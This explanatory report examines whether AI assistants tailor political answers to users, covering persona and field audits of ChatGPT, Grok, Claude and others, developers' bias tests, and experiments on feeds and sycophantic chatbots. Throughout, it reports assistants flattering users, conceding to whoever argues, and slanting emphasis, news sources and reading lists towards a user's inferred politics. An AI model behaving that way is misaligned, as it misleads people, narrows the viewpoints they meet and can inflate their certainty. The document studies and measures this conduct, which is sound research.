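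Finally, anyone who reads a published article can rebut it, and outsiders can at least look up the posts that a recommender promotes. An assistant's answer normally exists only in one person's account, so narrowing is harder to see, and errors and slants last longer because nobody on the other side reads them. Ruth could send Dale a link to her conversation to compare answers, but this would not necessarily show why the answers differed. ChatGPT may list the memories and past chats that contributed to an answer, but according to OpenAI the list can be incomplete, and shared links leave it out.

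## How much do assistants tailor political answers in tests and in ordinary use?

Researchers use two main methods to compare what an assistant writes for different people. In a persona audit, they invent the users, so they know exactly what information the assistant has about each one. In a field audit, they record the answers real people get on their own accounts. Persona audits of chat assistants have nearly always found tailoring, and sometimes a lot of it. A field audit of ChatGPT in the last days before the 2026 midterm elections also found tailoring, but the average effect was small.

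### Stating the user's politics outright

The simplest persona audits tell the model the user's politics. In June 2023 Lazovich put a line such as "The user is a Democrat" into GPT-3.5's system prompt, then asked it about nine presidential candidates, 101 senators and 39 news outlets, 100 times for each kind of user. A second program scored how positive each answer was. Answers about senators were less positive the further the senator's politics were from the user's, and the drop was larger for senators to the user's right than for those to the user's left.

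The two descriptions of Donald Trump mentioned earlier, only one of which included his impeachments, were the most and least positive that the model wrote about him, so they don't show a typical gap. Some of the tailoring was easy to spot, as when the model told a Republican that the *Wall Street Journal* might match their views and a Democrat that it might not.

Nehring, Gabryszak and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models are Echo Chambers*, typed 333 opinions adapted from tweets into five chatbots, on topics such as abortion, atheism, feminism and climate change. The chatbots agreed about three times as often as they disagreed, with ratios ranging from 1.6 to 6.2 across chatbots. Agreement alone is weak evidence of tailoring, because a chatbot that agrees with somebody who calls climate change a serious threat may be giving the answer it gives everyone. To detect tailoring, researchers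 have to compare the answers different users get to the same question.

In *LLMs are ideological chameleons*, Soares, de Almeida and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models on 56 pairs of opposing statements about Brazilian politics. Each model rated every statement on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" (−2) to "strongly agree" (2) under three system prompts: an empty one, one saying that the user identified with the left, and one saying that the user identified with the right. A model's position is in effect its agreement with the right-leaning statements minus its agreement with the left-leaning ones, so it can range from −4 to 4.

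All 21 models shifted their answers towards the user's views. With no information about the user, 20 of them fell on the left of the scale, though some only slightly. For a right-wing user, they all moved right, and most crossed the midpoint. The shifts were largest on the economy and public security, and smallest on corruption, justice and democratic institutions. Larger models did not shift more or less than smaller ones.

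Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, moved least, but it agreed with more than 90 per cent of the statements whoever the user was. Because the statements come in opposing pairs, it must have agreed with both sides most of the time, which keeps its score near zero and leaves little room for it to move. A low score on this test can therefore mean either that a model takes consistent positions or that it agrees with everything.

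The test is good evidence that models follow a political cue, but it doesn't measure how often users give one or how the cue changes the content of an answer. La Banca (2026), in *Artificial intelligence acts as an 'ideological chameleon' and may deepen political polarization*, reports that the tailored responses leave out facts and opinions that conflict with the user's view, but the models in this test only picked one of five options, so they had no facts to leave out. A model that knows only a user's politics may also treat that information as a hint about which option to pick.

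*Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) followed models' answers through the campaign and found that cues such as "I am a Democrat" swayed them to different degrees. Cen, one of the researchers, told Fortune (2025) that developers might do better to start with a fairly generic answer and let the user shape it through conversation than to aim for a perfectly personalised answer in one go.

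### Leaving the model to infer them

Most people don't state their party before asking a political question, so Karadal and Keküllüoğlu gave ChatGPT personas with political opinions but no party label. They supplied the opinions through memory in some tests and custom instructions in others. ChatGPT tailored its answers most clearly when asked for three things that would improve the world. When its custom instructions contained four Republican opinions, none about immigration, it suggested securing borders and enforcing immigration laws. When the same opinions were in memory, it suggested individual responsibility and community action. Its answers about the effects of climate change were nearly the same for every persona, and its choice of news stories had no visible connection to the persona's politics.

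Karadal and Keküllüoğlu also measured word overlap, the share of all distinct words in two answers that appeared in both. The Republican persona's two sets of answers, one from memory and one from custom instructions, had an average overlap of 0.23. Each set overlapped slightly more with the Democratic persona's answers (0.24 or 0.25). If political tailoring had been the main influence on wording, the two Republican sets should have overlapped more with each other. The researchers asked most questions only once per condition, so chance could explain much of the difference in wording and some of the difference in content.

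ChatGPT also kept replying with counterarguments when the Republican persona sent 20 messages against diversity programmes and ten expressing doubts about vaccines. It stored those opinions only after the researchers explicitly told it to remember them.

Jain and colleagues, at MIT and Penn State, used the chat histories of 38 students in place of invented opinions. They asked two models to explain one policy the US government could adopt on each of ten subjects, including trade, abortion and immigration. For each subject, a model wrote one explanation with the student's history and one without it. The student saw both in random order and rated, on a four-point scale, how close each came to their own views.

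On average, the history made no significant difference, with an estimated effect of 0.18 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and −0.04 for GPT-4.1 Mini. The effect depended on whether the model could work out the student's politics. Jain and colleagues asked each model to guess, then had the students rate the guess's accuracy. GPT-4.1 Mini's guess was at least somewhat accurate for 71 per cent of students and Claude's for 45 per cent. When a student rated the guess very accurate, the explanation written with their history was a quarter to half a point closer to their views than when the model had declined to guess.

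The students gave the two explanations different ratings about half the time. Since the average effect was close to zero, many of the explanations written with a history must have moved away from the student's views. Some of this is probably random variation, because each explanation was generated only once.

Jain and colleagues ran a separate test on personal advice, using stories from a Reddit forum whose readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. Besides the raw chat history, this test used a memory profile, a short summary of the user drawn from the chats. With the profile, the share of replies that found no fault with the user rose by 45 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT-4.1 Mini, but did not change significantly for GPT-5.1. With the raw history, it rose by only 12 points for Gemini and 2 for Claude. The political test used only the raw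 history, so it may understate what a product with memory would do. But a model could flatter users about personal quarrels without slanting its answers on political issues.

### Arguing with ChatGPT and Grok

*AI Pandering*, by Bisbee and colleagues, has the most elaborate personas. In January and February 2026, the researchers had a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek play five kinds of American: a populist right-wing activist, a mainstream conservative, a centrist, a mainstream liberal and an anti-establishment progressive. Each persona had a confrontational, a curious and a sympathetic version, and the researchers ran each of the 15 combinations 100 times. The simulated users discussed immigration, election integrity and vaccines with ChatGPT (running GPT-4o) and Grok. They never named their ideology but argued for its positions over several messages.

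The chatbots converged towards the simulated user's starting position in 60 to 90 per cent of conversations. The researchers instructed the simulated user to persuade the chatbot, and to end the chat with one codeword if it succeeded and another if it decided that the chatbot would never agree. The simulated user therefore judged its own success, which matters when interpreting the result.

By this measure, agreement ranged from 50 to 98 per cent across the 15 combinations. Confrontational users recorded agreement less often than sympathetic ones with the same politics. The chatbots may have conceded less to them, but a persona told to be impatient and blunt may also be slower to accept that the chatbot agrees. To check that the simulated users weren't the ones giving way, the researchers had GPT-4o read the conversations. It judged that the users had held their position in more than 85 per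 cent of them under most conditions.

A high rate of agreement can also mean that the user was right. One of the liberal's positions was that American elections are overwhelmingly secure, and a chatbot that accepts this isn't pandering. The populist's positions included the claim that questioning elections is a legitimate democratic act, which a chatbot can accept without agreeing that any election was stolen. So the 60 to 90 per cent figure doesn't measure how far the chatbots' answers shifted. The study's several comparisons between personas come closer to measuring that.

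Recommendations of news sources differed sharply between personas. Grok made 95 per cent of its recommendations of right-wing outlets to the two conservative personas, and 81 per cent of its recommendations of left-wing outlets to the two liberal ones. Each pair would have received 40 per cent if Grok had ignored politics. The outlet labels come from AllSides, which rates media bias. Grok spread its recommendations of centrist outlets far more evenly. ChatGPT showed the same pattern, but it suggested liberal and centrist sources more widely, whereas Grok suggested Fox News more widely.

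Book recommendations also varied with the user's politics. Grok made 98 per cent of its recommendations of Naomi Klein, a left-wing critic of capitalism, to the progressive user. Recommending books is the closest an assistant comes to behaving like a recommender system, and the findings resemble the strong tailoring that Haroon and colleagues found on YouTube's homepage. People who follow such suggestions would get one-sided reading lists as well as chats.

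After each conversation, the researchers asked the chatbot the same factual questions in the same chat. Some asked for a number from 0 to 100, such as how confident we can be that the 2020 elections were secure. The chatbots gave different numbers to different personas, though Grok's average on the election question was about 80 or higher for all of them.

Results varied more on questions that called for a written answer. When asked whether many illegal immigrants voted in 2020, ChatGPT gave the populist a flat "no" in about 60 to 70 per cent of its answers, compared with more than 85 per cent for centrists and liberals. The other answers typically acknowledged "concerns" or "allegations" before adding that investigations had found no evidence. ChatGPT told nearly every persona that vaccines do not do more harm than good, and it gave every persona much the same explanation of the main cause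 of global warming.

Bisbee and colleagues suggest that the chatbots adapt their answers where they have room to hedge. The Brazilian test fits this, with large shifts on economic policy and small ones on democratic institutions. This matters for filter bubbles because people who worry about lost viewpoints are mostly concerned with questions that leave room to hedge, such as whether tariffs were worth their cost. Consistent answers about vaccines are little evidence that a model will answer those questions consistently.

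The effect appeared early in a conversation and then grew slowly. The user's and chatbot's messages typically scored between 0.7 and 0.8 on a measure of similarity in meaning, and each further turn added only 0.0016. The measure is imperfect because a rebuttal also resembles the message it rebuts, but the scores show no sign that each reply went much further than the last.

Bisbee and colleagues describe their estimates as an upper bound. Their simulated users expressed an ideology more clearly and consistently than most people do, which made the ideology easier for a chatbot to recognise. A person who asks one question about immigration between requests for a recipe and a cover letter gives the chatbot far less to adapt to.

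### Conversations that people really had

Bisbee and colleagues checked whether anything similar happened outside the laboratory using WildChat, a collection of conversations that a free service running on ChatGPT's models had logged with its users' consent. They looked for 60 pairs of terms that the two American parties use for the same thing, such as "death tax" and "estate tax", or "illegal immigrant" and "undocumented worker". They scored each side of a conversation from −1 (only liberal terms) to 1 (only conservative terms), and excluded conversations where the user had asked for a particular perspective.

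In the 7,674 political conversations that remained, each additional point on the user's score was associated with a 0.32-point increase in the chatbot's. On average, someone who used only conservative terms would get answers scoring about 0.64 higher than someone who used only liberal ones. The slope was the same when the researchers compared only conversations on the same topic, and rose to 0.42 when they compared different conversations by the same person. ChatGPT therefore seems to have responded to the wording of the current conversation rather than to a fixed impression of the user, which makes sense because it may have had no record of earlier chats.

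An assistant can echo a user's words and still present opposing views. If someone asks whether voter fraud is common, the answer will probably contain the phrase "voter fraud" even if it says there is hardly any. An answer about the "death tax" can set out the full case for the tax. A model could also use neutral terms for everyone while leaving out half the arguments. Word choice does carry some slant, and a conservative who always reads "illegal immigrant" misses a small reminder that others see the matter differently. But the WildChat result is evidence about vocabulary, so it can't show that anyone met fewer viewpoints. The conversations also came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which newer models have long since replaced.

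### Real accounts before the 2026 midterms

*What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, is much closer to ordinary use. Between 31 October and 3 November 2026, the centre recruited 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, all states with competitive Senate races. Participants described their politics to the researchers, who did not share this with ChatGPT. They then installed a browser extension that sent a set of questions through their own accounts.

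The questions covered where the candidates stood, how the current administration was doing, whom to vote for, and local election news. One was Ruth and Dale's question from the example above, about how tariffs had affected the country. The extension sent each question four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. ChatGPT rarely gives the same answer twice, so the researchers needed the two answers without memory to see how much variation to expect from chance.

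Two AI judges, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated every answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to 3 (favours the Republican side), with no information about whether memory had been on. The gap between an answer with memory and one without was 0.12 standard deviations wider than the gap between two answers without it, or roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. With memory on, answers shifted by an average of 0.10 standard deviations towards the participant's own party, as the filter bubble idea predicts.

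The average shift is about 0.08 of a point, the same as if one answer in twelve moved a full point towards the user's views and the other eleven did not move. With average shifts, the answers given to a Democrat and a Republican would end up about 0.16 of a point apart. No user could detect a shift this small from their own chats.

When asked how to vote, ChatGPT gave an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers, according to the judges. Memory made no substantial difference to the sources or the tone. The slant seems to have come from what the answers emphasised, so an audit of sources would have missed it.

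These results are preliminary, and the Princeton team warns that the numbers may change as it refines its methods and data. The evidence for a shift towards the user's own side (p < 0.05) is weaker than the evidence that memory changes the slant of answers at all (p < 0.001). Even with memory off, the model often still has access to the user's name, approximate location and some data about how they use the product. If ChatGPT was already tailoring answers to those details, the comparison would understate the total amount of tailoring.

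An average over 160 people can also hide a few large effects. If Jain and colleagues are right that a model must first work out the user's politics, most of the shift may come from participants who had already talked about politics with ChatGPT, while those who used it for spreadsheets may have got much the same answers either way. A separate team at MIT is also studying how answers vary between users. Hsu reported in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* that the team thought it was too early to draw firm conclusions about bias or accuracy, though one of the project's leaders, Adam Berinsky, said voters should be wary of treating AI as a neutral source.

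### Why the two audits differ so much

The audits by Bisbee and colleagues and by the Princeton team differ in almost every part of their design. On one reading, the first found that chatbots concede to most users who argue with them, while the second found that one chatbot's answers hardly changed with the user.

| | *AI Pandering* | Center for Information Technology Policy |
|---|---|---|
| What the assistant could learn from | A user who argued for one side over several messages | Whatever memory held from a real person's past use |
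| Product | ChatGPT with GPT-4o, and Grok, early 2026 | ChatGPT in participants' own accounts, autumn 2026 |
| Questions | A debate, then factual questions and requests for recommendations | Plainly worded questions about the election and the administration |
| Outcome | The simulated user's verdict, outlets recommended, stated confidence | Partisan slant as rated by two AI judges |
| Comparison | Users of opposite politics | The same user with memory on and off |

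The strength of the signal is probably the main reason for the difference. Bisbee and colleagues' populist in effect told the chatbot his view on a subject before asking about it. The Princeton participants' accounts might have held a remark about a church, a union or a pickup truck, and often nothing political. Jain and colleagues' results support this explanation, because tailoring occurred in their test only when the guess about the user was accurate.

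The version of the model may matter too. OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in 2025 because it flattered users, while GPT-5.1 showed no significant increase in agreement when Jain and colleagues gave it a user's history. This doesn't show that newer models have stopped tailoring, since GPT-5 Nano, a small model from the same generation, was among the three models that shifted most in the Brazilian test.

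The questions differed in how much they invited agreement. In a debate, the other party keeps pressing for a concession, and a polite reply usually grants something. A question like "Where do the Senate candidates in Ohio stand on corporate corruption?" expresses no opinion to agree with. The apparent conflict over sources comes from a similar difference. Bisbee and colleagues asked the chatbots which outlets they would recommend, while the Princeton team looked at the sources ChatGPT used when answering other questions. An assistant could recommend Fox News to a conservative and still rely on the same news agencies for all users when describing what happened at a rally.

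Finally, the figures of 60 to 90 per cent and 0.10 standard deviations measure different things. The 60 to 90 per cent is the share of conversations that ended in agreement, including agreement with positions the chatbot might have endorsed for anyone. The 0.10 standard deviations is how far an answer moved, so it would be low even for a very consistent shift if each answer moved only slightly.

No study has varied these features one at a time, so nobody can say how much of the gap each explains. Ordinary use probably falls between the two. The Princeton researchers wrote the questions themselves, so their figure is best read as an estimate of what memory adds to a neutral question. It leaves out whatever a user's own wording would add, and both WildChat and OpenAI's tests with charged questions suggest that wording has an effect. Somebody who types "Why are we taxing our own shoppers to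 protect a few mills?" gives ChatGPT a cue through the wording as well as through memory.

The field audit doesn't fully support any of the four positions. Assistants adjust political answers for people who never asked them to, as those who predict a tighter bubble maintain, and they do it by changing emphasis, which a feed can't do. But the measured adjustment is about as small as sceptics would have guessed. It is also consistent with convergence, since opposing partisans get nearly the same answer. That could change if companies build memories that record more of a user's politics, or if people start regularly arguing with their assistants.

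### What developers measure

Developers test their own models for political bias, but they mostly look for an overall lean rather than for answers tailored to each user's views. These tests address the complaint developers hear most, that a model leans the same way for everybody. Fortune (2025) reported, for example, that President Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, had accused Anthropic of promoting liberal ideas.

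Anthropic's main test uses pairs of requests. eWeek's *Anthropic* gives the example of asking the model for one essay arguing that the Affordable Care Act, Barack Obama's health insurance law, strengthens healthcare and another arguing that it weakens healthcare. The model does well if both essays are equally detailed and engaged. According to Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 scored 95 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 96 per cent before the midterms.

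Equal treatment of the two requests is valuable because it lets Dale get as good a case for free trade as Ruth can. But a model that fully tailored its answers to each user's views would also score 100 per cent, because it would write each side's essay equally well. The test has no user whose politics the model could infer, so it can't detect a model that volunteers one side of the argument to people who seem likely to favour it.

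The results also depend on which model grades the answers. Anthropic used Claude as the grader, then had GPT-5 grade 250 of the prompts as a check. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the two graders differed most over Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers as even-handed when one was helpful and neutral in tone but did not do what the user had asked.

OpenAI's test of roughly 500 questions, worded with five degrees of slant, comes closer to measuring tailoring because the wording gives the model a cue about the user. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that GPT-5 showed about 30 per cent less bias than its predecessors. According to The Decoder, when the model did show bias, it often offered personal opinions, framed the issue from one side or amplified the user's charged language. The last two count as tailoring here because the model amplifies the user's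 own position. The questions came without any history, so the test covers tailoring to a single message but not tailoring based on six months of memory.

OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01 per cent of ChatGPT's real answers show signs of political bias. This is compatible with the less reassuring Princeton result. Most of what people ask ChatGPT has nothing to do with politics, so slanted answers would be a tiny share of the total even if a fair number of the political ones were slanted. Checking answers one at a time can also miss slant by emphasis, which shows only when someone compares the answers different users get.

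### How many people ask

The size of the effect on the public also depends on how many people consult an assistant about politics, and survey estimates vary widely. Pew Research estimated that 8 per cent of American adults have used AI for information about elections, while a survey for the National Conference on Citizenship and the Carter Center put the share at 40 per cent. The Center for Information Technology Policy, which cites both, attributes the gap to how the pollsters asked. Somebody who once used ChatGPT to check a polling station's opening hours might say yes to a broad question and no to a narrow one.

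Some voters ask assistants to help them choose candidates. The New Republic describes Robert Siebelink, a Californian Democrat with 61 candidates for governor on his ballot in 2026. He uploaded the ballot to Claude and asked which candidates fitted his values, and Claude helped him narrow the race to two Democrats. Siebelink asked for this tailoring and told Claude what to base it on. A voter guide that ignored his values would have been of little use to him. The tailoring may still have narrowed what he read, since he finished the whole ballot in half an hour and presumably learned very little about the other 59 candidates.

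Many more people read AI-written text about politics without opening an assistant. In a 2025 Pew survey, 65 per cent of Americans said they at least sometimes saw AI summaries in search results. The audits above tested chatbots or the models behind them, so they do not show whether a search engine's summary of the tariff debate changes with the person searching.

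## Does slanted or agreeable content change opinions?

In the Princeton audit, memory moved ChatGPT's political answers about a tenth of a standard deviation towards the user's own party. How much that shift matters depends on how such answers affect readers.

Suppose Dale, the steelworker, rates his support for tariffs at 70 on a scale from 0 to 100. Agreeable answers might reinforce his view by pushing him to 80, or by leaving him at 70 but surer of it. Answers against tariffs might weaken his view by bringing him down to 60, or change it by bringing him down to 40. Agreeable answers might also keep him at 70 when a fuller account would have brought him to 60. Measuring only Dale, before and after, would show no change in that case, so a researcher would need a comparison group that got the fuller account to detect the effect.

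Many researchers also measure affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards its opponents. They usually ask people to rate both sides on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 to 100. Someone's policy opinions can change while these feelings stay the same, and vice versa.

### Facebook with the ranking off

During the 2020 American election, academics working with Meta gave some consenting Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months (Guess and colleagues, 2023, *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*). These users spent less time on the platforms and saw a substantially different mix of political content, but their political attitudes and polarisation did not detectably change.

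*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan et al., 2023) reports an experiment with 23,377 users that left Facebook's ranking on but cut what some users saw from like-minded friends, pages and groups by about a third. Those users saw more from the other side, but none of eight measures of their attitudes changed, including affective polarisation and ideological extremity.

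These are the sceptics' best experiments, because they were large and used people's real accounts. But they tested what happens when a long-standing influence weakens for three months. If Facebook had hardened someone's views years earlier, there was little reason to expect those views to soften in the last weeks of a presidential campaign.

Ludwig, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Putting 'filter bubble' effects to the test*, raise another objection to reading the chronological-feed result as evidence against filter bubbles. Removing the ranking changed several things at once. Users' feeds became more diverse but also contained more untrustworthy news, and the effects of these two changes could have cancelled each other out. This objection applies less to Nyhan and colleagues' experiment, which targeted like-minded sources directly.

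### Recommenders built for experiments

Ludwig and colleagues built their own recommender to isolate ideological filtering. They collected thousands of news articles about migration from German and American outlets of every political leaning and removed the outlets' names. In each country, a separate group of people rated some of the articles, and the recommender learned from their ratings what left-wing, centrist, right-wing and politically uninterested readers liked.

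In the main experiments, 1,786 Germans and 1,306 Americans each picked one of six articles to read, five times. Some were offered articles that people with similar politics had liked. Others were offered a mix in which half the articles were ones that people with different politics had liked, and a control group was offered a random selection.

Among moderates, the like-minded recommender increased ideological polarisation, moving their views on immigration further from the midpoint. For people at the very centre, the published estimates imply a rise of about a fifth of a standard deviation in both countries. The effect weakened among people with stronger political views, who may have had less room to become more extreme. However, the difference between moderates and everyone else was not statistically significant, so it is only tentative evidence that moderates are more susceptible. Affective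 polarisation did not rise in either country.

The balanced recommender lowered affective polarisation among German moderates but raised it among Germans with extreme views. It also did little to change what most people read, because their own choices offset most of the balance. Left-wing Germans picked an average of 2.82 articles that their own side had liked from balanced recommendations and 2.84 from like-minded ones.

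Liu, Baum and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization*, tested video recommendations on a site they built to resemble YouTube. Participants started with a video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose what to watch next from real YouTube recommendations, for up to five videos. One version of the site mostly recommended videos from the same side as the last one, and the other recommended equal numbers from both sides. The slanted version changed what people watched and how long they stayed but had little effect on their attitudes. The working paper reports three experiments with 7,851 people. The published version, *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025), reports four with nearly 9,000 and reaches the same conclusion.

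The slant in these experiments was stronger than YouTube's own, which makes the small effects more reassuring. But each participant had only one viewing session. Liu and colleagues say that they can't rule out effects from long exposure or on unusually susceptible people, and that academic experiments may be too small to detect effects of a realistic size. An effect too small to detect after five videos could still matter if it accumulates over thousands.

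### Switching X's ranking on

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) gave a platform's ranked feed to people who had not been using it, which none of these other experiments did. In summer 2023, X let users choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned active American users to one of the two and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study. About three-quarters had been using the ranked feed beforehand, so the experiment switched the ranking off for some people and on for others.

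The table shows how people who switched differed, in percentage points, from those who stayed on their old feed.

| Outcome | Ranking switched on | Ranking switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritises issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considers the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Does not view President Zelensky of Ukraine positively | +7.4 | −0.8 |
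| Follows conservative accounts | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the differences in the middle column are statistically significant, and none in the last column are. Affective polarisation and party loyalty did not change.

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people followed. The ranked feed showed users posts by conservative activists that they hadn't asked for, and some users then followed those activists. A chronological feed shows posts from every account a user follows, so the activists' posts still appear after the ranking is turned off. To check this, the researchers looked at what people's chronological feeds would contain after the seven-week experiment. Among people who had used the chronological feed beforehand, those who spent the experiment on the ranked feed would see 60 per cent more posts from conservative accounts than those who did not.

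If this is right, switching off the ranking on Facebook in 2020 could have had no effect even if the ranking had influenced people earlier. But the asymmetry could also reflect differences between the people who chose each feed. Those who had chosen the chronological feed were older, better educated and more likely to use X for news. The asymmetry remained when the researchers adjusted for such differences, but they couldn't adjust for traits such as a desire for control, which might affect both which feed people choose and how they react to a new one.

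The effect also seems to have come from Republicans and independents. Democrats' views hardly changed, although conservative posts made up 9.3 per cent of the political content in their ranked feeds, compared with 5.4 per cent in their chronological ones. The ranked feed appears to have reinforced existing views, or persuaded people who were already open to them, more than it converted opponents. The ranking also raised the conservative share for both groups, so the slant was shared.

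X's slant towards conservative content may not exist in other countries. Judith Möller, who worked on the Dutch newspaper simulation, said researchers would first have to check whether it exists in Germany, where only 5 per cent of people use X for news (heise online's *Elon Musk's Opinion Machine*).

Other researchers have shifted affective polarisation on X by changing how hostile the feed was. Science Media Centre Spain's *Independent research shows that X's (Twitter's) algorithm can influence political polarisation* describes the experiment, by Piccardi and colleagues (2025). For ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign, a browser extension reordered the feeds of 1,256 volunteers so that they saw more or fewer posts expressing partisan hostility or anti-democratic attitudes. Feelings towards the opposing party warmed by about two degrees on the thermometer among people who saw fewer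 of these posts, and cooled by about as much among those who saw more. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist commenting on the study, equated this to roughly three years of ordinary change.

Another commentator, Daniel Gayo Avello, thought the result challenged the Meta experiments. Quattrociocchi thought the two were compatible, because changing the ideological mix of a feed often does little, while changing its hostility has a measurable effect. His reading seems better, since Guess and colleagues changed the whole ranking, while Piccardi and colleagues changed one kind of post. It suggests that a chat assistant could give one-sided answers without making people dislike the other party more, as long as it stays civil.

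### Beliefs that arrive with the question

People can get one-sided answers from a system that knows nothing about them. Leung and Urminsky (2025), in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, studied how this happens in 21 studies with 9,906 people. They first asked participants what they believed about subjects such as nuclear energy, crime and caffeine, and what they would type into Google to learn more. Depending on the subject, between 9 and 34 per cent of the search terms were slanted towards one side. The slant tended to match the person's belief, but only weakly (correlations of 0.13 to 0.24).

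Few people seem to word their searches deliberately to confirm what they believe. When participants chose a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about, the correlation rose to 0.34, but only 8 per cent said they had done this.

Leung and Urminsky then assigned the wording at random, so that people's existing beliefs couldn't explain the results. People who searched Google for "nuclear energy is good" came away more favourable to it than people who searched for "nuclear energy is bad". ChatGPT's answers to the same two phrases also left readers' beliefs half a standard deviation apart, in the same direction, even though the answers acknowledged the opposing view. The gap was smaller than Google's on nuclear energy but larger on future crime rates.

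A broader answer can help. In one study, 793 people asked a chatbot how age affects mental abilities and got either the most relevant answer to the question as typed or an answer that gave several perspectives. Those who read the broader answers had more positive beliefs about ageing afterwards, averaging 3.98 against 3.40, and found the answers just as useful and relevant. With ordinary search, prompting people to search again did not weaken the link between their old beliefs and their new ones. Asking them beforehand to imagine having searched for the opposite reduced the effect of their search wording but did not remove it.

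The chatbot study measured beliefs only after people had read the answer, so it shows that the breadth of an answer affects what readers end up believing, but not how much any one reader's beliefs changed. The subject was also deliberately non-partisan. Age was in the news because of President Biden, and in an earlier study on the same subject the researchers left his name out to avoid stirring up party loyalties. They expect broader answers to have less effect on subjects where people resist changing their minds, and tariffs may be one of these for Dale.

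Sharma and colleagues used more political subjects. They had 115 Americans research universal healthcare, federal money for sanctuary cities, or student debt before writing a short essay. Some used an ordinary search engine and others a chatbot built on GPT-4, and both systems drew on the same balanced set of 47 documents. The researchers classified each query by whether it fitted the person's existing view. The share of queries that fitted was only 1 percentage point higher than the share that went against the view with the search engine, but 15 or 16 points higher with the chatbot, depending on whether it showed its sources.

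People wrote longer queries to the chatbot than to the search engine and put more of their opinions into them. One participant, asked to look into student debt, called American colleges greedy and overpriced while asking a question. But search engine users also favored their own views when choosing which articles to open, clicking on an average of 4.5 that agreed with them and 3.3 that didn't. Comparing queries alone therefore overstates how much narrower the chatbot users' research was.

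The chatbot did not change people's stated attitudes, and their essays were no more one-sided than those of people who used the search engine. But it may have affected how they judged new material. Afterwards, everyone read one article that supported their view and one that opposed it. On a five-point scale, chatbot users' agreement was 1.8 or 1.9 points higher for the supporting article than for the opposing one, compared with 0.8 points higher for search engine users.

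Another experiment used a chatbot set up to express an opinion. The middle two columns of the table give the number of agreeable questions or sentences minus the number of disagreeable ones, as a percentage of the total.

| The chatbot's opinion | Questions | Sentences in the essay | Shift towards the user's own side (six-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the user's | 43% | 52% | 0.27 |
| Neutral | 16% | 35% | 0.00 |
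| Opposite to the user's | 12% | 16% | 0.08 |

An agreeing chatbot strongly affected what people asked but had a much weaker effect on the attitudes they reported. The difference in attitudes between the agreeing and neutral chatbot groups narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.053). The neutral group came from the first experiment, so the researchers did not randomly assign all participants at the same time.

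The effect on questions still matters because it suggests a feedback loop that doesn't require the chatbot to remember the user. A user could ask a slightly slanted question, get an agreeable answer, and then ask a more slanted question. The user might not notice, since participants did not rate the agreeing chatbot as significantly more biased in their favour than the neutral one.

### Chatbots that take the user's side

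Sharma and colleagues gave their agreeing chatbot an opinion and a selected set of documents to draw on. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, tested sycophancy more directly, in three experiments with 3,285 people. Participants talked briefly with a chatbot about gun control, abortion, immigration or universal healthcare. The researchers told some chatbots to validate the user's view and others to challenge it. In the first two experiments, they also gave some chatbots no instructions, and a control group talked about cats and dogs.

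*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that agreeable chatbots made people's attitudes 2.7 percentage points more extreme and raised their certainty by 4.0 points. Chatbots that challenged people made their attitudes 2.3 points less extreme. The chatbot without instructions, which was the closest of these to what someone gets by opening ChatGPT and asking about gun control, had no significant effect on extremity. The researchers had not predicted this.

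The third experiment separated the effect of validation from the effect of facts. It involved 1,183 people, according to *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026). When the chatbots offered one-sided facts, people who had talked to an agreeable one ended up more extreme than people who had talked to a disagreeable one. There was no such difference when the chatbots only validated or disagreed, though validation made the conversation more enjoyable.

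A company could therefore remove the flattery that users notice and leave the part that affects their opinions. If Dale's assistant stops praising his insight but still mainly lists jobs that tariffs saved, its answers may reinforce his view as much as before. Participants generally saw the agreeable chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased.

Ordinary chatbots also favour the user's side when they choose arguments, but this doesn't necessarily push people further that way. Conlon and Schwardmann (*AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, 2026) gave 1,510 Americans ten decisions each from a set of 30. These included how much money to share with a stranger, how to invest, and whether to support a policy that would raise household incomes by $5,000 but cause 10 per cent inflation. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then decided alone, after talking to an ordinary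 chatbot for about three minutes, or after talking for the same time to a chatbot that the researchers had told to make them feel confident in their leaning.

The ordinary chatbot offered 63 per cent more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Even so, people with opposite initial leanings made choices 0.22 standard deviations closer together after using it than similar people who decided alone. The more sycophantic chatbot weakened this effect but didn't push people significantly further apart than deciding alone did. Of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82 per cent had predicted that the ordinary chatbot would drive choices apart.

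The likely explanation is that a lopsided answer can still contain arguments that are new to the reader. Suppose Ruth, the bicycle importer, gets five arguments against tariffs and three in favour, which is close to the ratio in the experiment. If she had already thought of the five, only the three in favour are new to her. By the same reasoning, one-sided answers should do the most harm to people who haven't yet heard the arguments on either side.

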